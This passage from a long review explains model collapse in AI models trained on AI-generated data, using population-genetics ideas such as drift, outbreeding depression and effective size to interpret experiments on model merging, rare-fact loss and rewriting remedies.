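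Wei and colleagues also trained four image generators on different selections of classes from CIFAR-10. One had all ten classes, and the others had two or three each, such as cats and deer. Denser exchange between the generators generally made their differences shrink faster. Isolated generators stayed different, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability rather than meaningful specialisation. Differences between lineages can therefore come from separate deterioration as well as from what each has preserved.

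Neither experiment counted rare items. Geneticists traditionally compare subpopulations by allele frequencies, but they also have measures based on allelic diversity, according to *Optimal Management of Genetic Diversity in Subdivided Populations*. Similarity scores and average outputs are closer to the frequency measures. Two models could have almost the same average output even if one had lost thousands of rare facts that the other retained.

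### When exchange spreads errors

A model that trains on another model's output can also pick up its errors. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Human data and models that never retrain count as stable sources. They define a model as collapsing if its error, divided by the error of a model trained on the same number of human samples, grows without limit.

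They prove that a model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, or if it receives data, even indirectly, from such a model. For example, three models that train only on one another all collapse. A fourth model that mixes their output with human data also collapses, even if 90% of its data is human. But a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if a chain of arrows leads from a stable source to each of its sources, and none of them receives data, even indirectly, from an unstable one.

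In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, four models depended on a model that never retrained, and their errors stayed below five times the benchmark over 50 rounds. The researchers then made the fixed model retrain on the output of a model that trained only on it. This created a closed loop that fed all the others, and the largest error exceeded 80 times the benchmark. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, with image quality stabilising without the loop and getting worse with it.

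Contamination would harm word frequencies less than the theorem implies, because a frequency must stay between zero and one, while a regression weight can drift arbitrarily far from the truth. If a model gets 90% of its data from people and 10% from a lineage that has lost a word, the word keeps 90% of its original frequency.

Rare knowledge can also be less safe than the theorem suggests. A model that never retrains is stable because its errors do not grow, but like any single teacher, it can be a bottleneck. Its students can all avoid collapse under this definition and still lack every fact it failed to learn.

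### Splitting a fixed dataset

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether it is better to train one model or several on a fixed amount of data. They split about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part and generated a dataset of the same size. Hodel and West then pooled and shuffled the outputs, divided them equally among the models, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

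The experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A single model had the best average over the first two or three rounds, but a group of four did best over all ten. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little data, but it improved later. With models of about 350 million weights instead of 125 million, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text made the differences between groups smaller but hardly changed the best number of models.

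Drift does not explain this benefit. The models exchanged all their outputs every round, so under the copying model they would be nearly one population with an unchanged total size. In the main experiment they also used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and so resembles sharpening much more than drift.

Hodel and West suggest that the benefit arises because each model in a large group trains on less of the degraded text, and because another model's output can correct errors that a model's own output would reinforce. Pairing two different kinds of model worked better than pairing two of the same kind, which supports the second explanation. But the experiment measured perplexity, which depends mostly on common patterns, so it does not show that splitting a dataset among models preserves rare facts.

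### Averaging models

Developers can also combine models directly, usually by averaging their weights. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare favourable trait at every cross, so the trait would disappear before selection could spread it. Mendel's finding that offspring inherit discrete units resolved this objection.

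Averaging models' output distributions has the effect that Jenkin described. Each time a lineage is averaged with a partner that lacks an item, the item's frequency halves. After ten such merges, an item that started with 1,000 expected copies would have about one.

For a very rare item, however, Gilestro proves that averaging several parents is no worse than copying one of them at random. Suppose one parent in ten has an item and, on its own, would contribute an average of 0.05 copies to the child's dataset. Copying a random parent gives a 10% chance of choosing the one with the item, and then about a 5% chance that the child gets it. Averaging all ten gives 0.005 expected copies. Either way, the item survives about 0.5% of the time. If that parent would instead contribute 20 copies, the item survives 86% of the time with averaging, compared with 10% with copying.

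Another method keeps each item at the highest frequency that any parent gives it. In Gilestro's simulations, this retained more of the rare items with each additional parent. But the method needs a verifier to decide which parent to trust, because otherwise it would also keep every parent's mistakes.

If only one of N parent models has learned a particular change, averaging their weights reduces that change to 1/N of its size. Averaging outputs causes a similar dilution, but the two methods are not equivalent, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

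### Merging specialists or keeping them separate

Gilestro tested merging on small language models. Each base model had three specialists, trained on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each specialist was an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged base model. On easy tasks, the merged models did better than any of the specialists they were made from. With a base model of 500 million weights, the merged model answered 65% of questions correctly and the best specialist 59%, averaged over five training runs. With 7 billion weights, the averages over three runs were 87% and 81%.

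Geneticists call the corresponding advantage of sex the Fisher-Muller effect. Without recombination, two useful mutations in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant, so their lineages compete and one mutation is lost.

On harder tasks, averaging the 7-billion-weight specialists scored 41%, the same as the best specialist. Routing, which sends each question to the specialist trained for it, scored 50% and did better than averaging in all three runs. Gilestro argues that routing helps most when averaging scores well below what the specialists could achieve together. On the easier tasks, the large base model already did well, so averaging could do little harm.

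Routing avoids dilution by keeping the specialists separate, so it does not create a single successor with all their abilities, and someone has to store every specialist. These tests also gave the router the correct specialist for each question. Choosing the right specialist is easy when the questions come from three known families, but much harder when a question is about a rare fact that only one of many models has retained.

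### Why merges fail

Two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights, because renumbering a network's hidden units leaves its output unchanged. Averaging the two networks' weights can therefore combine units that do unrelated things. Gilestro corrected for this by aligning the units of small image classifiers before merging them. For two networks trained on the same task, alignment reduced the extra error caused by merging from 0.04 to 0.001. For networks trained to give conflicting labels to the same images, the extra error stayed at about 0.50.

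Language models showed the same contrast. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for an ambiguous instruction to sort a list. Each specialist scored 23% to 25% on these questions, while the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs. Merging specialists in unrelated tasks caused no such drop. Training them for twelve passes through the data instead of one raised the merged model's accuracy from 76% to 95%, although their weights moved further apart.

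Asking two models the same questions before merging them can reveal problems that comparing their weights does not. Across 39 pairs of specialist models, the rate at which the two models disagreed had a correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost by merging. The distance between their weights had no detectable correlation with that loss.

Factual errors could create similar conflicts. If one model gives a minor composer's correct birth year and the other gives no answer, merging might only weaken that knowledge. If the other confidently gives a wrong year, the merged model's answer can't match both parents. Gilestro measured accuracy on families of tasks rather than individual rare facts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

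### Merging in every generation

Gilestro also followed three lineages of a language model with 1.5 billion weights for six generations. In each generation, every lineage trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of old skills. Gilestro repeated the experiment with three random seeds and compared several rules for merging.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
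| Merge only if it beats keeping the parent | 79% |
| Stop merging after an early generation | 79% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

When models were forced to merge with another lineage, their accuracy stayed close to that of the unmerged lineages for three generations, then fell from 65% to 27%. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier did less damage. The ancestor lacked the newest skills but had no conflicting conventions, just as a plant grown from an old seed can still breed with its descendants.

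Some skills required the answers "yes" and "no", while another required "1" and "2". Gilestro concludes that these conflicts determine how much damage each merge does, and that something that increases over the generations determines when the damage builds up. When Gilestro delayed the conflicting skills until the last two generations, accuracy still began to collapse in generation four, before they arrived. The increasing factor could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, which rose together in every version of the experiment.

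This result weakens Gilestro's broader claim that conflicting conventions caused every failed merge. Conflicting conventions clearly caused failures in the tests with two parents, but repeated merging can apparently fail without them. The experiment used only three lineages, one base model and three seeds, so it is too small to show how often such failures would happen elsewhere.

### Outbreeding depression

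Crossing two healthy populations sometimes produces offspring that are less fit than either parent, which geneticists call outbreeding depression. One cause is epistasis, in which a gene's effect depends on other genes. Each population may have a combination of genes that works well, and recombination can break up both combinations.

A model could have the same problem if its skills depend on one another. Suppose one model writes and reads dates with the day first, and another does so with the month first. Each reads its own dates correctly, but a merged model that wrote dates like one parent and read them like the other would misread the dates it wrote.

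Gilestro reproduced outbreeding depression only in simulation, where lower rates of recombination worked better when traits depended more on one another. It is still a hypothesis that outbreeding depression occurs in large language models, and nobody has a good way to measure how strongly two real skills depend on each other.

A developer can make many candidate merges and keep only the best, which natural populations cannot do. In Gilestro's simulations, this recovered the benefits of recombination even where merging without this selection did harm. With language models on hard tasks, choosing among candidates beat a blend fixed in advance in every run, including one where the fixed blend failed badly. However, a developer who tests only common skills could choose a merged model that has lost rare facts.

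## Experiments on images, words and facts

If drift is the only force acting on a chain of models, rare items should disappear first, and a lost item should never return unless outside data brings it back. Richness, the number of distinct items, should fall long before heterozygosity, the chance that two random samples differ. An item's average frequency across many chains should stay the same, however much it changes in any one of them.

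A clean test would follow particular items through many chains of models in which each model trains only on random samples of the previous model's outputs. Few experiments come close to this design, because most researchers tested whether models deteriorate, not which force is responsible.

### The early experiments and a repeat

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned the small language model OPT-125m on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model every 64-token block of that collection, had it write the next 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations. Over the generations, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When each training set also included a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

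Drift is only one possible cause of this decline. The models generated text with beam search, which acts like sharpening. Every continuation started from human text, so human data kept entering the loop. The version that kept 10% of the original data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so it is hard to tell how much that data contributed.

Le repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same model and articles but without these problems. The models wrote by random sampling, with no human prompts, and every run used the same number of passes. Without human text, perplexity rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations. With 10%, 30% or 50% human text in every training set, it levelled off at 68, 56 and 52. The deterioration therefore doesn't depend on beam search, and the human prompts in the first experiment may have hidden some of it.

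The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* gives an example of the decline. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, although it dated one church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

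Sina Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar early experiments on image generators, which lost quality or variety unless each generation received enough fresh real images. Le notes that favouring better-looking pictures during sampling preserved quality but made variety fall faster. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), Yanzhu Guo and colleagues found that text also became less varied when they repeatedly fine-tuned language models on the output of earlier ones, especially in creative tasks. Both groups measured average variety, so we can't tell from their results which items disappeared first.

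Researchers still lack a standard test for model collapse. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the experimental literature as fragmented, with studies using different tools and measures of collapse. They are building shared software for such studies.

### Do rare items go first?

Le tested this by measuring how much probability models gave to words in human text held out of training. The text came from abstracts of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, too late to be in OPT-125m's pretraining data. Human abstracts made up 30% of each training set. In the later generations, the models' loss on rare words was 0.48 nats per word higher than that of a model trained only on human abstracts. On the 1,000 most frequent words, it was 0.21 nats higher.

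The models gave a typical rare word about 62% of the probability they should have, compared with 81% for a frequent word. Word length may account for part of this gap, because Le adds up the loss over all the tokens in a word, and rare words usually have more tokens.

Facts followed the same pattern. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and wrote sentences about them using 16 templates. In a training set, 200 of the people appeared hundreds of times, 800 a few times and 1,000 about once. Each later training set combined fresh, true sentences with the previous model's output. With 10% fresh sentences, accuracy over all 2,000 people fell to 11%. Accuracy on the 200 most frequent people barely declined, and since they make up a tenth of the total, accuracy on everyone else must have been close to the 2% expected from guessing.

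For images, Shumailov and colleagues' supplement shows the outputs of a variational autoencoder gathering around the average over nine generations as unusual ones disappear.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports a different order of loss. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, with T-shirts as the common kind and bags as the rare kind, at 20%. Each generator trained on 128 images. In the main run, 72 of these were fresh real images and 56 came from the previous generator. The researchers added random noise to each generated image's compressed code before decoding it. A classifier then counted all the bags and the typical bags, which were those it scored as at least as bag-like as the median real bag.

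After six rounds, the classifier still counted over a fifth of the outputs as bags, so the number of bags alone would not have revealed that typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier counted as bags, which added about 2.3 percentage points to the bag share of the recycled images in each round. It had also pushed around 70% of the typical bags out of the typical range.

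Here typical members of the rare category became rarer and atypical ones more common, the opposite of what happened with the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added the noise, which in genetic terms is a high mutation rate between neighbouring items. Without it, typical bags kept 82% of their original share. Even so, defining items too broadly can hide losses, since the label "bag" survived while most of what made the images recognisable as bags became rarer.

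### Do lost items come back?

A model that only copies word counts cannot produce a word missing from its data, so its losses are permanent. A neural network might recover a lost item, but most experiments with networks start each generation from pretrained weights, which still contain human knowledge.

Starting from a base model's weights slows the decline but doesn't necessarily stop it. *SIGMA* (2026) describes an experiment that restarted every generation from the same base model and measured how much its outputs varied in meaning. The variation shrank slowly but steadily for 50 generations. Since the weights were reset each time, the changing training data must have carried the loss forward.

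Le compared restarting from the pretrained weights with continuing from the previous model's weights. On the abstracts, continuing was worse. The extra loss per rare word was 0.83 nats instead of 0.48, and it was still growing by 0.07 per generation when the restarted models had levelled off. On the invented facts, continuing was much better:

| Fresh, true sentences in each training set | Accuracy when restarting | Accuracy when continuing |
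|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

Models trained only on fresh sentences scored 55%, so continued training could score higher than training only on true sentences. Each generation added the facts in its new training data to those it had already learned.

The two results are compatible because the pretrained weights held a broad vocabulary but no information about the invented people. Restarting from those weights therefore restored rare words but erased whatever the previous model had learned about the people. Knowledge lost from the text could return only from a store outside it, much as a plant can return from buried seed. None of the papers on these experiments lists which individual words or facts vanished and later reappeared, so permanent loss in a fully closed chain of networks remains mostly an inference from theory.

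### Does richness fall first?

Drift should barely affect heterozygosity in experiments of this size. Le's OPT-125m training sets contained 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. Even if each block counted as one independent sample, ten generations would remove only 0.25% of the heterozygosity.

Le counted the distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words of output, a rough guide to everyday variety, but did not measure heterozygosity. In one run, each model wrote twice as much text as needed and Le kept a random half. After ten generations, only 57% of the rare words remained, but the output had 940 distinct sequences per 1,000 words. The maximum is 1,000, so this kind of variety can have fallen by at most 6%. Some of the remaining variety may have come from errors, since garbled text is varied too.

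In another run, Le kept the half of the text to which the model assigned the highest probability. Only 5% of the rare words remained, and the number of distinct sequences fell to 267. Both runs discarded the same amount of text, so selection caused the difference between them.

Drift is a plausible cause when rare items disappear but overall variety holds up. If overall variety also drops sharply within a few generations, and the samples are large and varied, this suggests that something is favouring common items. Drift alone therefore probably doesn't explain the narrowing that Guo and colleagues observed.

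### Similarity across the web

The web offers a much larger but less controlled test. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) analysed 33 monthly samples of newly published English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. Pages were more similar in meaning, on average, in months with more AI-written text (correlation 0.47). AI-written or AI-assisted pages were also 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages were.

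Monthly correlations are weak evidence of causation. The share of AI text rose over most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily, such as the mix of topics or the kinds of site that the Internet Archive collected, could produce a similar correlation. The direct comparison between AI and human pages avoids the problem of change over time, but the two groups could still differ in topic if people use AI mostly for certain kinds of page. Both results also depend on an AI detector and on a single long paragraph from each page.

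The effect on the whole web could be small even if AI is the cause. When 35% of pages involve AI, about 12% of random pairs consist of two such pages. If pairs with one AI page are no more similar than pairs of human pages, average similarity rises by 4%. Like heterozygosity, this average could stay almost the same even if thousands of rare subjects disappeared.

The web also does not yet resemble a long chain of generations. The models that wrote these pages had learned mostly from human text, and drift could not narrow such a large body of text so quickly. A consistent preference is a more likely cause. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as human ones, and drift would not push thousands of separate websites toward the same cheerful tone.

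They found no significant link between AI text and factual errors or uniform style. This does not establish that there is no link, particularly for facts, since 50 people did all the checking. Checking the claims on a page also cannot reveal facts that the page leaves out. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), AI rewrites sometimes made a collection of news articles more varied, but rewrites by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped names of people, places and organisations at more than twice the rate of human adaptations.

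AI text is also spread unevenly, which affects how much of it reaches the next model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined over five million pages and found that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026. It was most common on the pages least central in the web's network of links. Developers who favour well-connected pages would collect less of it, though they could also miss rare human knowledge on obscure sites.

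### Do average frequencies stay constant?

For models that count words, the predictions apparently hold even when the source text changes. Besides the fixed texts, Le tested a changing one, drawing each generation's fresh data from a window of 3,000 sentences that slid through the combined text of Darwin and Melville, so new words kept arriving and old ones leaving. Drift with immigration predicted the share of rare words to within one percentage point in all 15 combinations of window speed and amount of fresh data.

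Zhang and colleagues compared their results with a pure copying model, in which each generator reproduces the proportions in its training set. The image generators in their experiment copied less faithfully than in this model. The researchers counted a chain as a failure if typical bags had fallen below half their original share after six rounds.

| Real images out of 128 | Noise added | Chains that failed | Failures predicted by pure copying |
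|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42% | 22% |
| 72 | no | 9% | 4% |
| 72 | yes | 35% | 21% |
| 112 | yes | 8% | 5% |

Extra random variation could explain the additional failures, but not the lower average. Pure copying would have kept the average share of typical bags at its original level, but the share fell to 82% even without noise. If the chains had settled by then, the generator was losing about 11% of typical bags with each copy, and the 72 real images were offsetting much of the loss. Gilestro's autoencoder also sharpened its data.

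The genetic calculation can still be useful despite this bias. Zhang and colleagues trained many generators for a single generation, measured how their outputs differed from their training data, and used this to forecast six generations. For the four cases in the table, the forecasts were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for pure copying. In simpler two-dimensional tests, the method worked for nine of ten kinds of generator, with average errors below 6 points. The tenth kind produced more outliers with each generation, so measurements from the first generation predicted the sixth poorly.

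Frequencies also shifted consistently in Shumailov and colleagues' language model. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, as we would expect from beam search. They also produced a growing tail of text that the original model would never have generated, so sharpening and copying errors can evidently act together.

### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Agrees | Disagrees | Cannot tell |
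|---|---|---|---|
| Rare items go first | Le on words and facts; Shumailov and colleagues' autoencoder | Zhang and colleagues, within the category of bags | Alemohammad, Guo and Dolezal and colleagues, who measured averages |
| Loss is permanent without outside data | Word-count models, by construction | No clear case | Shumailov and colleagues and *SIGMA*, because human prompts or pretrained weights could restore items |
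| Richness falls before heterozygosity | Le, with random sampling | Le, when keeping the most probable text | Dolezal and colleagues, who did not measure richness |
| Average frequencies stay constant | Le's word-count models; Benati and colleagues' 30-state network | Zhang and colleagues; Gilestro's autoencoder | Guo and colleagues, who did not follow individual items |

The first prediction, that rare items are lost first, has the broadest support but is the least specific to drift. Sharpening also removes rare items first, as does a network's tendency to learn common patterns before rare ones. The fourth prediction distinguishes drift from these other causes, and trained networks often don't match it.

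### Fluent models that forget facts

A model can still write well after it has started to lose knowledge. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, on Wikipedia text in which the previous generation of the model had written 25%, 50% or 100% of the words. After each round, they asked the model multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and world religions. At first, its accuracy fell while it still answered in the right format and with high confidence. When all the training text was synthetic, the model later stopped following instructions and wrote gibberish.

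Drift in the number of copies is a doubtful explanation for this order. It would fit the order, since every sentence gives a model practice in grammar while very few mention a particular fact, but most of the tested facts probably never appeared in the training text. The model had already learned them, and further training on other subjects may have overwritten them, which would be catastrophic forgetting. Keisha and colleagues regard knowledge collapse as distinct from catastrophic forgetting, but they report no run on human text alone, which would help to separate the two.

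Their other results fit forgetting at least as well as drift. When they used Wikipedia passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell about 15 times more slowly, perhaps because the related text kept the model's existing knowledge in use. The answers to one of their sample questions also changed in a way that is strange for a lost item. The original model got the question wrong, the first retrained model got it right in all three runs, and later generations got it wrong again.

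Sampling settings also reduced variety, because the models generated text with top-k and top-p sampling, which discard improbable words. In a run on general text, the entropy of the output fell from 4.2 to 2.5 nats, equivalent to a drop from about 67 equally common words to 12. Drift in 8,000 blocks of text could not have caused such a large drop in 15 generations.

Accuracy also depended on the prompt. On American history questions, it collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above guessing until about the eighth when the prompt simply asked for a short answer. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore due to the models becoming less able to handle a prompt format.

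A single round of contamination may do little harm. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) found no loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned small models on contaminated text. Their synthetic text came from one generation, so they did not test the effect of repeated copying.

Le's invented facts are a better test of drift because the training text includes each one. The models retained fewer of them than drift predicts. With 10% fresh sentences and pure copying, a fact with five expected copies should appear in over 80% of training sets, but the models' accuracy on people outside the 200 best known was close to guessing.

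Models can also retain facts that are no longer true. In another version, Le moved each person to a new city with a fixed probability between generations. When that probability was 40% and 30% of sentences were fresh, restarted models named an outdated city for 8% of people, and models that continued from earlier weights did so for 21%. Models trained only on current sentences did so for at most 3%. The advantage of continuing over restarting was 17 percentage points, down from 46 when nobody moved. In the island model, this corresponds to an island that still holds its old alleles after the mainland has changed.

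### When a few copies are not enough

In the urn, even an item with one copy has the right expected frequency in the next draw. A network may need to see a fact several times before learning it, and until then it will often state the fact wrongly. A rare fact then leaves fewer correct copies per original copy than a common one, so its rarity speeds up its decline.

Ecologists call this an Allee effect. In some species, animals in a small population struggle to find mates or to defend themselves, so each leaves fewer offspring than it would in a larger group. Below a certain size, this makes the population shrink.

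A simple rule illustrates how this might work for facts. The numbers are invented, not measured. Suppose a fact has k correct copies in the training set, and each round of training and sampling multiplies them by

1.1k/(k + 10).

The term k/(k + 10) represents recall, which reaches one half after ten exposures. The factor 1.1 lets well-learned facts gain a little at the expense of others. The multiplier is exactly one at 100 copies, so a fact with fewer copies declines and one with more grows.

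| Copies at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 85 | 76 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 258 | 350 |

Under drift alone, a fact with 50 copies would have about a one in 5,000 chance of disappearing within ten generations. Under this rule, it nearly always disappears soon after the tenth. The decline also speeds up, from a loss of 8% in the first generation to more than half in the tenth, so early measurements would make the fact look safer than it is.

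If recall reaches one half after h exposures and the growth factor is a, the threshold is h/(a − 1) copies. When h is 10, lowering a from 1.1 to 1.01 raises the threshold from 100 copies to 1,000. If a is 1 or less, there is no threshold, and every fact declines unless fresh data supports it.

The evidence supports half of this explanation. Models are better at recalling facts that appear more often in their training data, which is enough to put rare facts at a disadvantage. Before any recursive training, Le's model recalled 31% of the facts that appeared about once, 65% of those that appeared a few times and 99% of those that appeared hundreds of times. Le also cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, in which language models did poorly on real facts that rarely occurred in their training data.

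The exact threshold is much less certain. The illustrative rule gives a recall of only 9% after one exposure, so Le's model learned considerably faster. A value of h = 2.5 fits better and would move the threshold to 25 copies. But Le chose the training settings to produce high, middling and low accuracy in the three groups, so these figures are weak evidence of how many exposures a large model needs. They also do not show a sharp minimum, since a single exposure often worked, and they provide no evidence for the growth factor of 1.1.

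We can check whether imperfect recall accounts for Le's losses. Let K be the number of copies a fact would have in entirely fresh data, and g the fresh share. Without the growth factor, and ignoring random variation, the number of correct copies settles where

k = gK + (1 − g)·k²/(k + 2.5).

With K = 5 for the middle group and K = 1 for the rarest, overall accuracy should be about 35% when 30% of the sentences are fresh and 20% when 10% are. Le measured 19% and 11%. The calculation correctly predicts lower accuracy with fewer fresh sentences, but it underestimates the loss. One reason may be that Le counted a fact as known if the correct city was the model's most probable answer. A model that passes this test will still often name another city when it writes by random sampling.

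### How generalisation can rescue an item

Shared weights can also preserve items that would otherwise be lost to drift. In the urn model, a lost phrase can never return. But a network that has learned from "brown dog" and "black cat" how colours and animals combine can still produce "brown cat" after that phrase has disappeared from its training data.

Random mutation almost never restores a lost item, but a network that has learned the pattern can give a missing phrase roughly its proper probability. If that probability is one in 100,000, the phrase will appear about ten times in the next million samples, so it can return in a single generation.

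Generalisation can also let a network pool differently worded copies of a fact. Suppose 16 sentences state a fact, each in different words. In the copying model, each sentence has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation, but the chance that all 16 disappear is about one in nine million. A network that connects the wordings can learn the fact from any that survive and regenerate the others. The fact's survival therefore depends on its total number of exposures across all wordings, provided the network recognises them as equivalent.

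Irregular items get no such help, and generalisation may even work against them. A model trained on too few examples of the past tense "strove" will probably write "strived", because the regular pattern has far more examples. Over generations, this would act as selection for items that follow a rule.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) analyses how patterns survive when each network learns from its predecessor's outputs. The networks use only linear operations, which makes the mathematics solvable. Every generation sees every input, so sampling cannot remove any item, but training stops before the network has learned everything.

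In a network with a single layer of weights, each generation multiplies the strength of a pattern by about

1 − e^(−δt/τ),

where t is the training time, τ sets the general speed of learning and δ is the strength of the pattern in the inputs. If each generation learns 95% of a pattern, 36% of it remains after 20 generations. All patterns fade in this way, so the original language eventually disappears even without drift.

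Deeper networks behave differently because they can finish learning a strong pattern before they make much progress on a weak one. If training stops in between, the strong pattern passes on almost intact and the weak one is lost. This resembles the threshold in the Allee effect, except that the outcome depends on the strength of the pattern rather than the number of copies. Many different items can support the same pattern, so a rare item that follows a strong pattern may survive while a more common exception does not. It is uncertain whether large language models behave similarly, since they are not linear and developers train them differently.

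People simplify languages in a comparable way. Jarvis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Simon Kirby and colleagues taught participants invented names for scenes of moving, coloured shapes, then used each person's answers to teach the next. The names became easier to learn, mostly because people reused the same name for different scenes. Everything that moved horizontally became "tuge", whatever its shape or colour. In a second experiment, when several scenes shared a name, the researchers kept only one of those scenes when teaching the next person. The names then developed reusable parts, such as a prefix "l-" for blue and an ending "-plo" for bouncing, and the language could distinguish scenes that the first group had merged.

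## Remedies from conservation genetics

A zoo with room for only forty gazelles cannot enlarge its herd, so its geneticists try to slow the loss of variation at that size. They choose which animals breed and how often, freeze sperm, and bring in outside animals when a herd declines. Developers have similar options because they decide which texts a model trains on and how many times. These remedies would supplement a steady supply of fresh human data (the one-migrant rule) and data accumulation. Breeders designed most of them to counter drift, so they may help less where a filter or the model's own biases remove an item.

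### Equal contributions

Effective size is about n/V, where V is the variance in the number of copies that each sample leaves. Breeders can rarely raise n, but they can lower V by evening out family sizes. For N animals that each pass on two gene copies on average, the effective size is

Nₑ = (4N − 2)/(V + 2).

Random breeding gives V = 2 and an effective size of about N. If every animal has exactly two offspring, V is zero and the effective size is about 2N. The effective size can't go higher because each animal carries two copies of each gene and passes one at random to each offspring. Any particular copy still has a one in four chance of reaching neither of the two offspring.

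Copying text involves no such randomness. If each of n samples leaves exactly one copy, V is zero and n/V is infinite, so every item keeps its frequency and drift stops, even in a small dataset.

A developer can approximate this by having a model rewrite each human document once, instead of having it write new documents from a keyword or short prompt. Under the copying model, a fact that appears in only one human document has a 37% chance of being absent from an equally large dataset of freely generated documents. In the rewritten dataset, it is absent only if the rewrite left it out.

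Equalizing contributions is not worthwhile if it requires discarding sources. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives the example of a population of 10 females and 15 males, which has an effective size of 24. Removing five males equalizes the numbers of each sex but lowers the effective size to 20. A developer who deleted pages until every website contributed equally could similarly lose rare items.

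### What a rewrite leaves out

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained small models to rephrase web pages, rewarding them for better writing and for staying close to the original's meaning, structure and length. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rewrites kept 95% of the key points. They omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites by larger models that were only given instructions.

Medical text fared worse. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion weights rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes. They checked a small sample fact by fact and found that Llama-3.1 kept 59% of the facts and Mistral kept 81%. In notes of over 2,000 words, Llama kept only 31%. Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words raised this to 79%, but the share of Llama's statements supported by the original fell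 from 90% to 87% because the model saw less context.

The table shows what such rates would mean for a fact that appears in a single document, if every rewrite dropped facts independently and at the same rate.

| Method | Fact survives 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation, drift only | 63% | 27% | 16% |
| Rewriting that keeps 95% of facts | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| Rewriting that keeps 81% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
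| Rewriting that keeps 59% | 59% | 7% | 0.5% |

Even the 95% rewriter would fall behind free generation after about 70 rounds, because nothing offsets its omissions. Under drift, some facts gain copies while others lose them.

The omissions in the hospital notes also followed a pattern. The rewrites tended to leave out medical devices and specific body spaces, and to add general terms for processes. This is selection for general language, and equal contributions cannot prevent it.

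Filtering the text after rewriting it makes the pages' contributions unequal again. Yu and Xiong kept only the best-scoring tenth of the rewritten text and mixed it with the best tenth of the human text. About 64% of the rewrites they kept came from pages outside that human tenth, so rewriting widened the bottleneck from 10% of the pages to roughly 16%, but most pages still contributed nothing. Models trained on the mixture did 4% to 15% better on 22 tests than models trained on the human text alone, though these tests do not measure knowledge of rare facts.

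*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports the largest comparison of rewriting with free generation, covering more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. The same generator either rephrased web pages or wrote textbook chapters from keywords in such pages. With large training budgets, models trained on a mixture containing one-third rephrased text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, whereas the textbooks often made models worse.

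This order is consistent with equal contributions, but they probably don't explain it. One round of drift hardly affects average loss, and the textbooks also differed from the web in style and content. A cleaner test would use one generator to make two datasets, one by rewriting every page once and the other by rewriting the same number of pages drawn at random with replacement. The random draw would miss about 37% of the pages and repeat others. Any difference in rare knowledge between models trained on the two datasets would then be due to unequal copying.

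*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) proposes a more cautious kind of rewriting, in which a model resamples only the tokens in a human document to which it assigns very high probability. Each document still produces one copy, and the less predictable words stay as a person wrote them. However, the method produces little new text.

### Minimising mean kinship

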